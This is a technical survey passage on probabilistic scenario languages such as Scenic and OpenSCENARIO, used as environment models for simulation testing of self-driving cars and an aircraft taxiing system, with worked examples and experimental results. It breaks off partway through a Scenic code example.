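# Probabilistic scenario languages as environment models for testing and verifying autonomous systems

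## What an environment model is and why tests of autonomous systems need one

A scenario language is a programming language for describing the surroundings in which engineers test a self-driving car, drone or robot, such as the road, the weather, the other road users and what they do. Two prominent examples are Scenic, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in 2018, and OpenSCENARIO, a pair of standards from the industry association ASAM. A program in such a language is an environment model, an explicit description of everything outside the vehicle that can affect it, precise enough to simulate or reason about. Engineers run most of these models in simulation because, as *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) notes, exhaustive testing on real roads is costly, impractical and dangerous.

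In a simple test, a self-driving car follows a lorry along a motorway, and the lorry may brake. The car is the ego, the vehicle being tested. A scene consists of the positions, speeds and other properties of the car, the lorry and the road at one moment. A trace is the record of how the scene changes over one run. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, treats a trace as a finite sequence of states, one per time step. A specification defines which traces count as safe or correct. Here it could be as short as "the gap never reaches zero". The simulator is the program that computes each new scene from the one before.

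In an open-loop test, a simulator replays a recording of a lorry, feeds the images to the car's software and logs the software's commands, which have no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what it meets next. If the car brakes early, the lorry is further away in the next image. If it keeps a long gap, another driver may pull in, leaving a different vehicle in front at half the distance. *ScenicProver* models this with an environment transition function. The function takes the current environment state, the system's output and a hidden state (such as the lorry driver's impatience), and returns a probability distribution over the next environment state and hidden state.

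### Why a test result presupposes an environment

Whether the car hits the lorry depends on how hard the lorry brakes. Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with the car 15 m behind, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The car travels 10 m before it starts to brake and another 40 m before it stops, 50 m in all. A lorry that brakes at *b* m/s² stops in 200/*b* metres. The car avoids a collision only if 15 + 200/*b* is greater than 50, so it hits any lorry that brakes harder than about 5.7 m/s².

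That determines what the car does in this situation, but its failure rate also depends on how hard lorries brake. If their braking rates are spread evenly between 2 and 6 m/s², the car collides in about 7% of runs. If they are spread evenly between 4 and 8 m/s², the same car collides in 57%. If no lorry ever brakes harder than 5.5 m/s², it never collides, as the calculation above proves. If we know only that the braking rate lies somewhere between 2 and 6 m/s², a collision is possible, but we can't say how often to expect one.

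People who verify hardware and software have long built this dependence into their method. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on automated verification and synthesis, lists three inputs to a verifier: a model of the system S, a model of the environment E and a property Φ. The output is a yes or no to whether S satisfies Φ in E, which one can write as

S ∥ E ⊨ Φ

where ∥ means that the two run together. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) adds that for a control system E is the part that closes the loop, and that writing E down makes the assumptions explicit. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, apply the same reasoning to systems with learned components. The driving software on its own is an open program: it waits for camera images that nothing inside it supplies. Joined to an environment model, it becomes a closed program, one that has a definite set of possible runs. Only then is there something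 to prove a statement about, or to estimate a rate over, though an estimate also needs probabilities.

Road testing also relies on an environment model, namely the unwritten assumption that future traffic will be similar to the traffic already encountered. A collision rate measured over a million kilometres describes the roads, seasons, hours and drivers that the test fleet happened to meet, so anyone who applies it to next year's traffic is making that assumption.

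The worry that the model will be wrong is harder to answer. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) acknowledges that a faithful and sufficiently precise model of the environment may be impossible to provide in some settings. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists environment modelling first among its five challenges and explains why earlier successes in verification do not carry over. A device driver or a cache-coherence protocol has a well-defined interface with its surroundings, but a car shares public roads with human drivers, whom researchers have so far modelled only with limited success.

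An environment model can be too permissive or too restrictive. If it lets the lorry do anything, including stop dead from full speed, the verifier will report collisions that no real lorry could cause. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* warns that models this permissive tend to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. If the model restricts the lorry too tightly, the verifier will miss real faults, a problem that *Sciduction* identifies as well known. The same paper reports that engineers can spend several months building a timing and power model of a fairly simple microcontroller by hand, and a motorway is much less orderly than a microcontroller. These difficulties affect the quality of E, but the formula still needs it, and a written model at least lets a colleague read the figure of 5.5 and object to it.

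An environment model needs to cover only the operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of conditions in which the makers intend an automated system to operate, such as dry motorways in daylight at up to 130 km/h. Test results for that domain would not cover a lorry braking on snow, because snow lies outside it. ASAM left the definition of ODDs out of scope when it planned its newer scenario language, and its *Normative references* (2024) point to separate standards for defining them, BSI PAS 1883 and ISO 34503.

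Falsification means searching simulations for a run that violates the specification. It is part of what Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) call safety validation. The Stanford AI Lab describes it as a contest in which an adversary tries to make the system fail by choosing disturbances such as sensor noise, the weather or the behaviour of other road users. In the lorry case, the search would soon find a braking rate of 6 m/s². Finding one violation shows that the model contains a failure, but finding none does not show that the model is free of them. Neither result gives a failure rate.

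### The lorry at four levels of detail

A modeller has to decide how much detail to specify. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual terms for levels of detail to Menzel and colleagues, who distinguished functional, logical and concrete scenarios. A fourth level, the abstract scenario, was first defined in 2021 and sits between functional and logical.

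A *functional* scenario is a sentence in ordinary language, such as "The car follows a lorry on a motorway and the lorry brakes hard." People can discuss it early in design, but a machine cannot run it, and someone still has to decide what deceleration counts as "hard".

An *abstract* scenario states constraints and relations in a formal notation. For example, it might require that the road has at least two lanes, that a lorry is ahead of the ego in the same lane, and that the lorry begins to brake while the ego is less than two seconds behind it. It does not specify a particular road or speed, so a tool may choose any that satisfy the conditions.

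A *logical* scenario gives ranges for named parameters. On a given stretch of road, for example, speed might range from 15 to 25 m/s, gap from 10 to 40 m, and braking from 2 to 6 m/s². Each combination of values from these ranges is one test. Neurohr and colleagues therefore define a logical scenario as a function from a parameter space X ⊂ ℝⁿ to concrete scenarios. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, the chapter of the standard that defines the levels, allows testers to choose combinations in fixed steps, at random or from a distribution, and cautions that some may be physically impossible. For example, if a fourth parameter limited the lorry's stopping time to between 3 and 5 seconds, the lorry could not travel at 25 m/s and brake at 2 m/s², because it would need 12.5 seconds to stop. The definition by Menzel and colleagues allowed conditions that relate parameters to one another. According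 to Neurohr and colleagues, practitioners did not adopt these conditions, so they never entered the standard for logical scenarios.

A *concrete* scenario fixes every value, such as a speed of 20 m/s, a gap of 15 m, and braking at 6 m/s² from the fourth second. Formally, it is a map C: T → 𝒮 that assigns a scene to each moment. In a closed-loop test, nobody can write down the ego's part of that map beforehand, because the ego's own software determines it during the run. ASAM and Neurohr et al. therefore distinguish two kinds of concrete scenario. A trajectory-level description contains every actor's position at every moment, as in a log of a finished run. In an attribute-level description, the tester fixes the values, and the models produce the motion when they run. A test case for a closed-loop simulation is concrete in this second, weaker sense.

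The ordering of the three formal levels matters more than the boundaries between them. ASAM defines this ordering by set inclusion, so scenario A is a concretisation of scenario B if B permits everything A permits. For example, "the lorry brakes at 6 m/s²" concretises "the lorry brakes at between 2 and 6 m/s²". Moving from abstract to logical always loses some of what the abstract scenario permits. ASAM points out that no finite collection of logical scenarios can replace an abstract one, because a single map allows endless locations, speeds and delays.

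Scenic does not fit neatly into this scheme. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), the expanded account of the language, defines a scenario as a probability distribution over scenes and over what the agents in them do. Its examples range from a car at exact coordinates, to the same car with some random noise, to "a badly-parked car", to any car on the road, and the program specifies probabilities in each case. The braking rate shows how Scenic differs from OpenSCENARIO DSL, the newer of ASAM's two standards. In Scenic, `Range(2, 6)` denotes a uniform distribution, so with speed and gap as before, the 7% follows. In OpenSCENARIO DSL, the range `[2..6]` is a constraint that defines a set of permitted values, and no percentage follows until an engineer or a tool adds a distribution. ASAM (2026) confirms that the current version has no built-in distribution function for parameter values,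 although users can attach an external one.

### The languages and their dates

A Berkeley technical report introduced Scenic in April 2018, and a conference paper followed in June 2019. That version described static scenes, and its developers used it to generate road images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* for training and testing a car detector. A preprint of October 2020 extended the language to agents that act over time. According to Scenic's release notes, version 2.0 added these dynamic scenarios and version 2.1 completed the syntax for combining several scenarios into one. Version 3, which its developers described in a 2023 paper, added three-dimensional geometry, exact object shapes and requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. The current release on PyPI, the public index of Python software, is 3.1.1.

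*GeoScenario* (Queiroz, Berger and Czarnecki, 2019) instead uses an XML format (nested, labelled text that programs can parse easily) built on OpenStreetMap, the free world map. Its successor, GeoScenario2, includes models of human drivers and pedestrians (GeoScenario, 2026, documentation dated 30 March).

OpenSCENARIO also began as an XML format. The firm VIRES promoted it in the research projects PEGASUS and ENABLE-S3 before ASAM took it over. ASAM's revision history runs from version 0.9.1 in September 2018 to version 1.4.0 on 8 May 2026, and dates version 1.0.0, the first under ASAM, to 13 March 2020. OpenSCENARIO files describe concrete scenarios and, since version 1.1 (March 2021), logical ones too.

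Work on a second language started before the first had reached 1.0. ASAM opened a concept project in January 2019 because it considered the XML format low-level and suited to simulation tools, whereas people who write tests needed something more abstract. The project eventually had about 90 contributors. They intended version 2.0 to contain everything in 1.x and to offer a migration path, but 2.0.0, which ASAM (2022) released on 20 July 2022, was incompatible with 1.x. ASAM maintained both lines under one name for a while, then split them into OpenSCENARIO XML and OpenSCENARIO DSL (for "domain-specific language"), as its *Backward compatibility* explains. DSL 2.1.0 followed on 7 March 2024, and the current version, 2.2.0, on 19 March 2026 (ASAM, 2026).

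| Language | Earliest dated version | Current version | What a file describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic | April 2018 (technical report) | 3.1.1 | A probability distribution over starting scenes and, since version 2, over agents' behaviour |
| GeoScenario | May 2019 | GeoScenario2 (documentation of 30 March 2026) | Traffic situations on an OpenStreetMap road network |
| OpenSCENARIO XML | September 2018 (0.9.1) | 1.4.0 (8 May 2026) | Precise, synchronised manoeuvres that start when trigger conditions hold |
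| OpenSCENARIO DSL | 20 July 2022 (as OpenSCENARIO 2.0.0) | 2.2.0 (19 March 2026) | Constraints on what may happen, together with checks and coverage measures |

Scenic, the XML format and the DSL developed in parallel, for different users. The Scenic report came five months before the earliest entry in ASAM's revision history and four years before the DSL, so Scenic was not a response to either, though researchers sometimes describe the languages as a succession. *VAST* (2026), a toolchain for testing cars that exchange data with other vehicles and the roadside, calls the XML format verbose and the DSL hard to learn, and presents Scenic as a remedy for both. Those complaints may well be fair. Toolchains now combine the languages, and *VAST* extends an existing scenario tool so that it can run Scenic programs on AWSIM, a simulator for the open-source driving software Autoware.

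## How a Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes and sensing conditions

A Scenic program lists the objects in a scene and leaves some of their properties to chance. Pure chance would not do. If a tester scattered twelve cars uniformly at random, Fremont and colleagues point out, some would face sideways and others would overlap. Their best-known example needs only five lines to produce scenes of one particular kind, a car that somebody has parked badly:

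```
from scenic.simulators.gta.model import *       # roads, curbs, cars
ego = Car                                       # carries the camera
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb            # somewhere along the curb
angle = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg  # crooked, either way
Car left of spot by 0.5, facing angle relative to roadDirection
```

This is the syntax of 2020. In version 3, Scenic puts the word `new` before each object.

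### The badly parked car, line by line

The first line loads a library for the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which serves here as the simulator. Scenic has only general geometry, so the library has to supply the places and vehicles. It defines `road` and `curb` as regions, meaning sets of points, and `roadDirection` as a vector field that gives the direction of traffic at every point of the road.

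The second line, `ego = Car`, creates the ego and takes all its properties from the defaults of the class `Car`, which can be random. A car gets a uniformly random position on the road and faces the direction of traffic there. Its model is chosen uniformly from thirteen, and its colour follows statistics on real car colours. The line therefore defines a distribution by itself. Scenic evaluates the defaults anew for each object, so the second car in the program gets its own model and colour.

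In the third line, `visible curb` is the part of the curb within the ego's view, which the library sets at 80 degrees wide and 30 metres deep. The 2020 definition ignores occlusion, so curb hidden behind a building still counts as visible. `on` picks a uniformly random point from that part of the curb. Because the curb has a direction, the point gets a heading as well as a position, and together they define a local coordinate system in which "left" has a meaning.

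The fourth line multiplies a random sign by a random size, so the result lies between 10 and 20 degrees on one side or the other, with each side equally likely. Scenic draws `angle` once, and every later use of the name refers to that same value. For example, if a program sets `x = Range(0, 1)`, the pair `(x, x)` always lies on the diagonal of the unit square. To get a fresh draw, a modeller has to use `resample`.

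The last line places the parked car with two specifiers, `left of spot by 0.5` and `facing ...`. A specifier is a function that takes some properties of an object and returns others. The first specifier puts the car's right side half a metre left of the curb, but Scenic stores the position of the car's centre, so the position depends on the car's width, which depends on its model. The heading depends on the position because `relative to roadDirection` means relative to the traffic direction at the car's position. Without those words, `facing angle` would turn the car 10 to 20 degrees away from north.

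Scenic determines the order of evaluation itself, so the author may write the two specifiers in either order. It collects the properties that the specifiers set, fills in the rest from the class defaults, and builds a graph of the dependencies between properties. It then evaluates each property after the ones it depends on, which here gives the order model, width, position, heading. Some specifiers set a property only provisionally. For example, `left of spot` would give the car the heading of `spot`, but `facing` overrides it. Scenic reports an error if two specifiers firmly set the same property or if the graph contains a loop. `Car left of (0, 0), facing roadDirection` has a loop because `left of` a bare point makes the position depend on the heading, and `facing roadDirection` makes the heading depend on the position.

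The five lines don't prevent the two cars from overlapping, but Scenic adds three requirements to every program: each object must lie inside the workspace, no two objects may intersect, and the ego must be able to see each object. An author can switch these off for a particular object and add others with `require`.

Scenic can also generate variations of a single known scene. After a description with exact coordinates, the statement `mutate taxi` adds normally distributed noise to the taxi's position and heading. The default standard deviations are 1 metre in each direction and 5 degrees in heading, and `mutate taxi by 2` doubles both. Scenic adds the noise before it checks the requirements, so the mutated taxi never overlaps another car.

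### What the program means

Each run of the program makes a series of random choices, and the product of their probabilities (or densities, for continuous quantities) is the probability of the run. Scenic discards every run that violates a requirement and scales up the rest so that they again sum to one. Write ω for the choices in a run, p(ω) for their product, and R(ω) for 1 if the run meets all requirements and 0 if it does not. The program then defines the distribution

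P(ω) = p(ω) R(ω) / Z

where Z is the chance that an unfiltered run meets the requirements. Fremont and colleagues give the smallest possible case: `x = Range(0, 1)` followed by `require x > 0.5` makes `x` uniform between 0.5 and 1.

When a program has two random variables, a requirement can change a distribution that it does not appear to affect. Suppose the lorry from the motorway test has a speed drawn from `Range(15, 25)` and a braking rate drawn from `Range(2, 6)`, and the program requires that it can stop within five seconds. Half of all draws fail this requirement. At 15 m/s the lorry needs a braking rate of at least 3 m/s², which three quarters of draws meet, but at 25 m/s it needs 5 m/s², which only a quarter meet. As a result, 62.5% of the surviving scenes have a speed below 20 m/s, compared with 50% before the requirement is applied. Similarly, if the widest of the thirteen car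 models fail to fit more often, each will make up less than a thirteenth of the output. A reader may have to draw samples to find out what distribution the ranges and requirements produce together.

A soft requirement is harder to interpret. `require[0.9] C` requires condition C to hold with probability at least 0.9. Fremont and colleagues suggest it for training sets, for example to ensure that 90% of the images contain a car driving on the right-hand side of the road. Scenic implements it by tossing a biased coin, enforcing C as a hard requirement with probability 0.9 and ignoring it otherwise. The result depends on when Scenic tosses the coin.

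Suppose C holds in 20% of scenes when nothing enforces it. If Scenic tosses the coin once for each scene it outputs, 90% of outputs must satisfy C, and of the other 10% a fifth satisfy it by luck. The total is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

Now suppose Scenic tosses the coin again after every rejection. A single attempt then succeeds with C true in 20% of cases, because the coin doesn't matter when C holds. It succeeds with C false in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of cases, when the coin happens to waive the condition. Among the successes, C holds in

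0.20 / (0.20 + 0.08) ≈ 0.71.

That is well below 0.9. The sampler flips the coin again after each failed attempt, and each flip is another chance to leave C unenforced, so scenes without C accumulate. Under this second rule, C holds with probability at least p only if it already holds in at least p/(1 + p) of unconstrained scenes, or 47% when p is 0.9.

The formal semantics and the software differ here. In their appendix, Fremont and colleagues treat the coin toss as one of the choices that make up a run, and they discard a failed run along with all its choices. Taken literally, that is the second rule, which gives 71%, although the same appendix asserts that the condition will hold with at least the stated probability. The software follows the first rule. According to the *Scene Generation* page of Scenic's official documentation, it chooses which soft requirements to enforce before it draws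 anything else, and after a rejection it restarts from the next step, keeping that choice. This gives 92%, so the statement in Scenic's *Statements Reference* that the condition holds "with at least that probability" is correct for the software. Anyone who reimplements the language from the paper's equations would get a different training set. To get exactly 90% in this example, a user of the software would write 0.875.

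### Drawing scenes, and what it costs

Scenic finds scenes by rejection sampling. It makes all the random choices, checks the requirements and, if any fails, starts over. This method is simple, works for any requirement that a program can check, and samples exactly the distribution defined above, but it can be slow. If a fraction Z of attempts succeed, Scenic needs 1/Z attempts on average. If the requirements contradict each other, it would never finish, so it stops after 2,000 attempts by default, according to the version 2 documentation. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds on average, Scenic would reach that limit without finding a scene about 14% of the time.

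The compiler prunes the regions from which it samples positions, to avoid attempts that are bound to fail. It can do this because the geometric relations between objects are the same in every run, since Scenic forbids `if` statements and loops that depend on random values, except inside the behaviours of moving agents. The first published version of Scenic (Fremont et al., 2019) had three pruning methods, and the extension to moving agents added a fourth.

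*Containment* applies when an object must fit inside a region such as the road. Before sampling, the compiler shrinks the region by a lower bound on the distance from the object's centre to the object's edge. On a 7-metre-wide road, the centre of a 2-metre-wide car must lie in the middle 5 metres, so the compiler avoids the 29% of attempts that would put the centre too close to the road's edge.

*Orientation* applies when two objects must be within some distance M of each other and their headings must differ by a certain amount, as with an oncoming car. The compiler divides the road into pieces of constant direction. For each piece, it finds the others with a suitable direction and keeps only the part within M of one of them. In the oncoming car example, this removes any one-way street with no opposing traffic within M.

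Pruning by *size* helps with wide arrangements, such as three lanes of dense traffic. If a piece of road is too narrow for the whole arrangement, some of the cars must be on another piece. The compiler therefore keeps only the parts of the narrow piece within distance M of another piece.

*Reachability* concerns objects that must reach a place within a given time. A car that must run a red light within 10 seconds and cannot exceed 15 m/s has to start within 150 metres of the junction, so the compiler removes all starting points further away.

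None of the four removes a valid scene, so the distribution stays the same. In experiments by Fremont and colleagues, every scenario they considered "reasonable" needed at most several hundred attempts and a few seconds, and pruning cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more in some cases. These scenes had a modest number of cars. Sampling is rarely the slow part of a test, however. In *VAST*, generating a scene took 0.084 seconds with one other vehicle and 0.093 seconds with sixteen, while simulating each scene took between 103 and 155 seconds.

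### Weather, light and sensor error

Rain and darkness also affect whether a camera detects a parked car. A Scenic program sets such conditions with global parameters, in statements such as `param weather = 'RAIN'`. According to the *Statements Reference*, these parameters have no semantics in Scenic itself. Scenic samples a value, attaches it to the scene and passes it to the simulator, which determines its effect. For example, *Grand Theft Auto V* offers fourteen kinds of weather, and the flight simulator X-Plane takes a cloud type and a percentage of rain.

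The effect of a line in a Scenic program depends on how the simulator renders the value it sets. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25%, so they started the range at 25. With a uniform range from 0 to 100, about a quarter of their rainy scenes would have looked dry, and nothing in Scenic would have revealed it.

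A modeller can also write the sensor's error directly as a distribution, without rendering an image. For example, the car's software could receive the true distance plus normal noise with a standard deviation of half a metre, or two metres in rain. Such a model runs quickly and is easier to analyse mathematically, but it contains only the errors that its author thought of. Running the real perception software on rendered images may trigger errors that nobody expected.

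Either way, the author has to decide which quantities depend on one another. It is easy to write one line for the weather, one for the sensor and one for the other drivers, and each line may be accurate on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rains in 10% of runs. In rain the camera detects the lorry late in 20% of runs and the lorry brakes suddenly in 20%. In dry weather the figures are 1% and 2%. The dangerous combination of late detection and sudden braking then occurs in

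0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0042,

or about 4.2 runs in a thousand. Averaged over all weather, late detection has a probability of 2.9% and sudden braking 3.8%. A program that draws them independently at those rates produces the combination in 1.1 runs per thousand, and so understates the danger almost fourfold. If lorry drivers braked suddenly less often in the rain, the error would run the other way.

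Sampling variables independently does less harm when searching for failures than when estimating how often they occur. If a simulator renders the weather, drawing rain and traffic separately still eventually produces every combination, so the failure will appear, but at the wrong rate. But if the program also draws the sensor error independently, the model has no link between rain and poor vision, and no amount of sampling will show that rain is the cause.

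Scenic can express dependencies between random values. A modeller can reuse one random value in several places or choose among weighted combinations of values, though this is less convenient than in ordinary code because Scenic bans `if` statements with random conditions. In the program for the taxiing study, there is no rain with probability 2/3, in which case all six cloud types are equally likely. Otherwise, the rain level is drawn uniformly from 25% to 100%, and only cloud types that can produce rain are allowed. The time of day is independent of both rain and cloud type.

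### A car detector in good and bad conditions

The first experiments with Scenic tested a car detector in isolation: SqueezeDet, a 2017 neural network that draws boxes around the cars in an image. Its scores are now mainly of historical interest because detectors have since improved. Fremont and colleagues wrote four general scenarios, with one to four cars facing within 10 degrees of the road direction, and generated 1,000 images from each to train the network. They used another 200 images as a general test set. They then fixed the time and weather, setting one version of the scenarios at noon in sunshine and the other at midnight in rain.

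Fremont and colleagues measured precision, the share of the network's boxes that contain a real car, and recall, the share of real cars that the network finds. Precision was 83.1% on the general test set, 85.7% in good conditions and 72.8% in bad ones. Recall was 92.6%, 94.3% and 92.8%, respectively. On rainy nights, the network found nearly the same share of cars as in good conditions, but the share of its boxes that were false nearly doubled. They suspected that the training set held too few rainy nights, since the default weather distribution makes rain less likely than sunshine. Because rain and darkness changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Two more versions of the program, one with a dry midnight and one with a rainy noon, would have separated them.

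A second experiment used Scenic to change the training data. The original images came from *Driving in the Matrix*, a collection of screenshots that other researchers had taken at intervals while the game's own drivers roamed about. The network did badly when one car partly hid another, so Fremont and colleagues wrote a short program that puts a second car 4 to 10 metres behind the first, as seen from the camera, and shifts it 1.25 to 2.75 metres to one side. They replaced 250 of the 5,000 training images with images from this program and repeated the training eight times with different random replacements.

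Precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8% (± 6.1) to 68.9% (± 3.2), while precision on the original kind of image barely changed, from 72.9% to 73.1%. Results varied enough between training runs that the gain in precision alone would leave some doubt. Average precision, a stricter summary measure, improved more clearly, from 61.7% (± 2.2) to 65.8% (± 1.2). Recall on overlapping cars rose by only 1.6 points, less than its spread between runs.

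The last experiment began with an image of one car in which the network detected three. Fremont and colleagues encoded the scene as a program and let one feature vary at a time, with 150 images for each variant. When only the background changed, precision stayed low, at 50.5%. When the car's model and colour changed, it rose to 80.3%, so those features had contributed to the mistake. Further variants suggested that the viewing angle and the car's closeness to the camera had also contributed. They then replaced a tenth of the general training set with images of close cars. Precision on general scenes rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell by about one point. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original image instead, the usual remedy at the time, lowered precision to 78.7%.

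The game has no map that other software can read, so the team reconstructed the roads from an aerial picture of its world. Errors in the reconstruction put cars on pavements or central reservations in some scenes, and people removed those images by hand. Scenic had sampled exactly from the distribution in the program, but the program's `road` region didn't quite match the game's roads, and removing images by hand added a requirement that nobody had written down.

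### An aircraft that lost the centreline

The taxiing study put a whole control loop to the test. TaxiNet was an experimental system that Boeing developed to steer an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing looks forward, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it points, and a conventional controller steers. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because many tests began further out, Fremont and colleagues relaxed this to

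◇[0,10] □ (CTE ≤ 1.5),

where CTE, the cross-track error, is the distance from the centreline in metres. In words: at some moment in the first 10 seconds the aircraft comes within 1.5 metres of the line, and from then on it stays there until the 30-second run ends.

Their Scenic program drew the time of day uniformly from 6 am to 6 pm, and the cloud and rain jointly as above. It started the aircraft up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and pointing up to 30 degrees away from the centreline. The Berkeley researchers did not know which images Boeing had trained the network on, so they could not target gaps in its training data. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

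Those percentages describe the program's distribution, which doesn't match conditions at any real airport. A third of the runs have rain, and a start 7 metres off the line is as likely as a start on it. The patterns among the failures are more informative. TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway near the 1,450-metre point, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings.

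At 8 am the system did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under cloud. The researchers looked through the images and saw that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that clouds make the shadow fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they wrote a new scenario with a clear sky in which only the time varied, and ran it in X-Plane with and without shadows. Without shadows, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared. This is good evidence that the shadow caused them, since nothing else differed between the two sets of runs. Someone writing an error model by hand would probably have missed this effect, because they would have had to consider the wing camera, the position of the sun and the cloud cover together.

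The researchers also repeated the failed runs with the controller using the true position instead of the network's estimate. Every run then met the requirement, so the network's estimates had caused the failures.

They went on to retrain it on images from the same Scenic program, keeping the training set at its original size:

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
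|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spaced scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time and cloud. The crossing remained difficult. Even the last version usually strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Adding images of hard cases could also lower performance. The network trained on random scenes had a success rate of 82%. Further training with 20% more images, all from the crossing, reduced this to 73%, while the same number of extra ordinary images raised it to 85%. So the SqueezeDet result, in which a few hard images helped without lowering performance, does not carry over to every system. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate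 clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never meant this prototype for service.

This study extended Scenic so that a programmer can mark some values as external parameters, which a separate search algorithm chooses. A program that uses them defines a distribution only once the algorithm has chosen their values. Because the algorithm learns from earlier runs, the scenes it produces become more likely to cause failures. After about 1,200 runs on one of the retrained networks, it had placed about 79% of its probability between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, compared with 10% in the original program. Such a search finds faults efficiently, but the share of failures among its runs no longer estimates the failure rate under the original program.

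### Roadside sensors and shared maps

A car may also receive information that its own sensors cannot supply, which *VAST* tests using Scenic 3.0 and the driving software Autoware. Roadside sensors send their detections to a shared database, the Dynamic Map, which transmits the positions and speeds of hidden vehicles to the car by radio. To make Scenic work with Autoware, the developers had to translate Autoware's map format, Lanelet2, into the road, junction, pavement and crossing regions and the field of traffic directions that a Scenic program needs.

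The first experiment tested whether requirements on the scene produce more useful tests. At a junction with buildings on the corners, it compared 25 runs in which the other vehicle started anywhere on its approach road with 25 in which it started near the junction and set off as the ego vehicle approached. A run counted as an edge case if the two vehicles came within 3 seconds of colliding at their current speeds, or passed the same point less than 2 seconds apart. The share of edge cases rose from 40% to 80%, and the average computing time per edge case fell from 260 to 110 seconds. The other vehicle also drove faster in the second set, averaging 11.5 m/s compared with 7.5 m/s in the first. The 80% figure measures how well the program concentrates on close encounters and doesn't indicate how common they are in traffic.

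The main experiment kept the distribution of scenes fixed and changed only the information available to the ego vehicle. Another vehicle ran a red light behind a blind corner, 50 times with the Dynamic Map off and 50 times with it on, using matched random seeds. Collisions fell from 39 (78%) to 20 (40%). With so few runs, the true difference could be anywhere between about 20 and 56 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be zero. Many of the collisions became near misses, as runs that came within 3 seconds of a collision without having one increased from 7 to 28. With the map on, the ego vehicle twice failed to reach its destination in time, which the developers attributed to excessive caution.

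The map in these runs received exact positions from the simulator, and the developers did not model delay, lost messages, outdated entries or errors in the roadside sensors. Their result therefore measures the value of perfect information about hidden traffic, and a real system would probably gain less. Even so, 20 collisions still occurred. In several, the ego slowed down for a distant vehicle that it knew about only from the map, and a nearer vehicle, programmed never to yield, drove into its side.

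## How the behaviour of other agents is written and run

In the *VAST* collisions, the vehicle that drove into the ego's side was following its programmers' rule to keep going and never yield. In Scenic, such a rule is called a behaviour. Fremont and colleagues define each sample from a program with behaviours as a starting scene and a policy. The policy is a function that takes the history of scenes and returns the next actions of every agent the program controls, such as half throttle with the wheels straight.

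A sample contains no trajectories. Where a lorry will be in ten seconds depends on what the ego does in the meantime and on how the simulator turns throttle into speed, and the program determines neither. Write s_t for the scene at step t, a_t for the agents' actions, u_t for the commands of the ego's software, π for the policy and F for the simulator. One step of a run is then

a_t ∼ π(· | s₀, …, s_t),  s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, u_t).

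The Scenic program supplies π and the distribution of s₀. The software under test supplies u_t, and the simulator supplies F.

### One time step

Scenic's *Execution of Dynamic Scenarios*, a page of the official documentation, gives the order of events within a time step in version 3. Slightly simplified, it is:

1. Scenic checks the requirements that apply over time and advances any scenario that coordinates others. If a requirement has already failed, it discards the run.
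2. It saves the values that the author has asked it to record.
3. It runs the monitors, which are small programs that watch the run without controlling an agent.
4. It ends the run if a stopping condition holds or time is up.
5. It resumes each agent's behaviour until the behaviour chooses its actions for this step.
6. It passes the actions to the simulator, which computes one step of motion.
7. It advances the clock and reads back the position, speed and other changing properties of every object.

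All agents choose their actions from the same snapshot, which Scenic read from the simulator at the end of the previous step. If two drivers reach an empty junction together, both find it empty, and if they run the same behaviour, they set off at the same time. The snapshot is also exact, because the simulator sends the true state of every object to the Scenic program at each step, as *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (Shenoy, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes. A pedestrian behind a van can therefore react to a car that a real pedestrian could not see, unless the scenario includes a line-of-sight condition.

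The length of the time step also affects when an agent reacts. At ten steps a second, a car travelling at 12 m/s covers 1.2 metres between decisions, so a reaction that should begin at 20 metres begins between 18.8 and 20 metres.

### A pedestrian who freezes

In this example, a pedestrian waits at the curb until the car is within 20 metres, then crosses, but freezes whenever the car is closer than 6 metres:

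```
model scenic.domains.driving.model

behavior CrossRoad(trigger):
    pace = Range(1, 2)                    # one draw per run, in m/s
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
        wait                              # stand at the curb
    try:
        while True:
            take SetWalkingSpeedAction(pace)
    interrupt when (distance from self to ego) < 6:
        take SetWalkingSpeedAction(0)     # freeze

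monitor NoLongWait(car, limit=100):
    waited = 0
    while True:
        require waited <= limit
        if car.speed < 0.1:
            waited += 1
        wait

scenario Crossing(trigger=20):
    setup:
        spot = new OrientedPoint on visible ego.laneGroup.curb
        walker = new Pedestrian right of spot by 1,
            facing 90 deg relative to spot,
            with behavior CrossRoad(trigger)

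scenario Main():
    setup:
        ego = new Car                     # the tested software drives it
        require monitor NoLongWait(ego)
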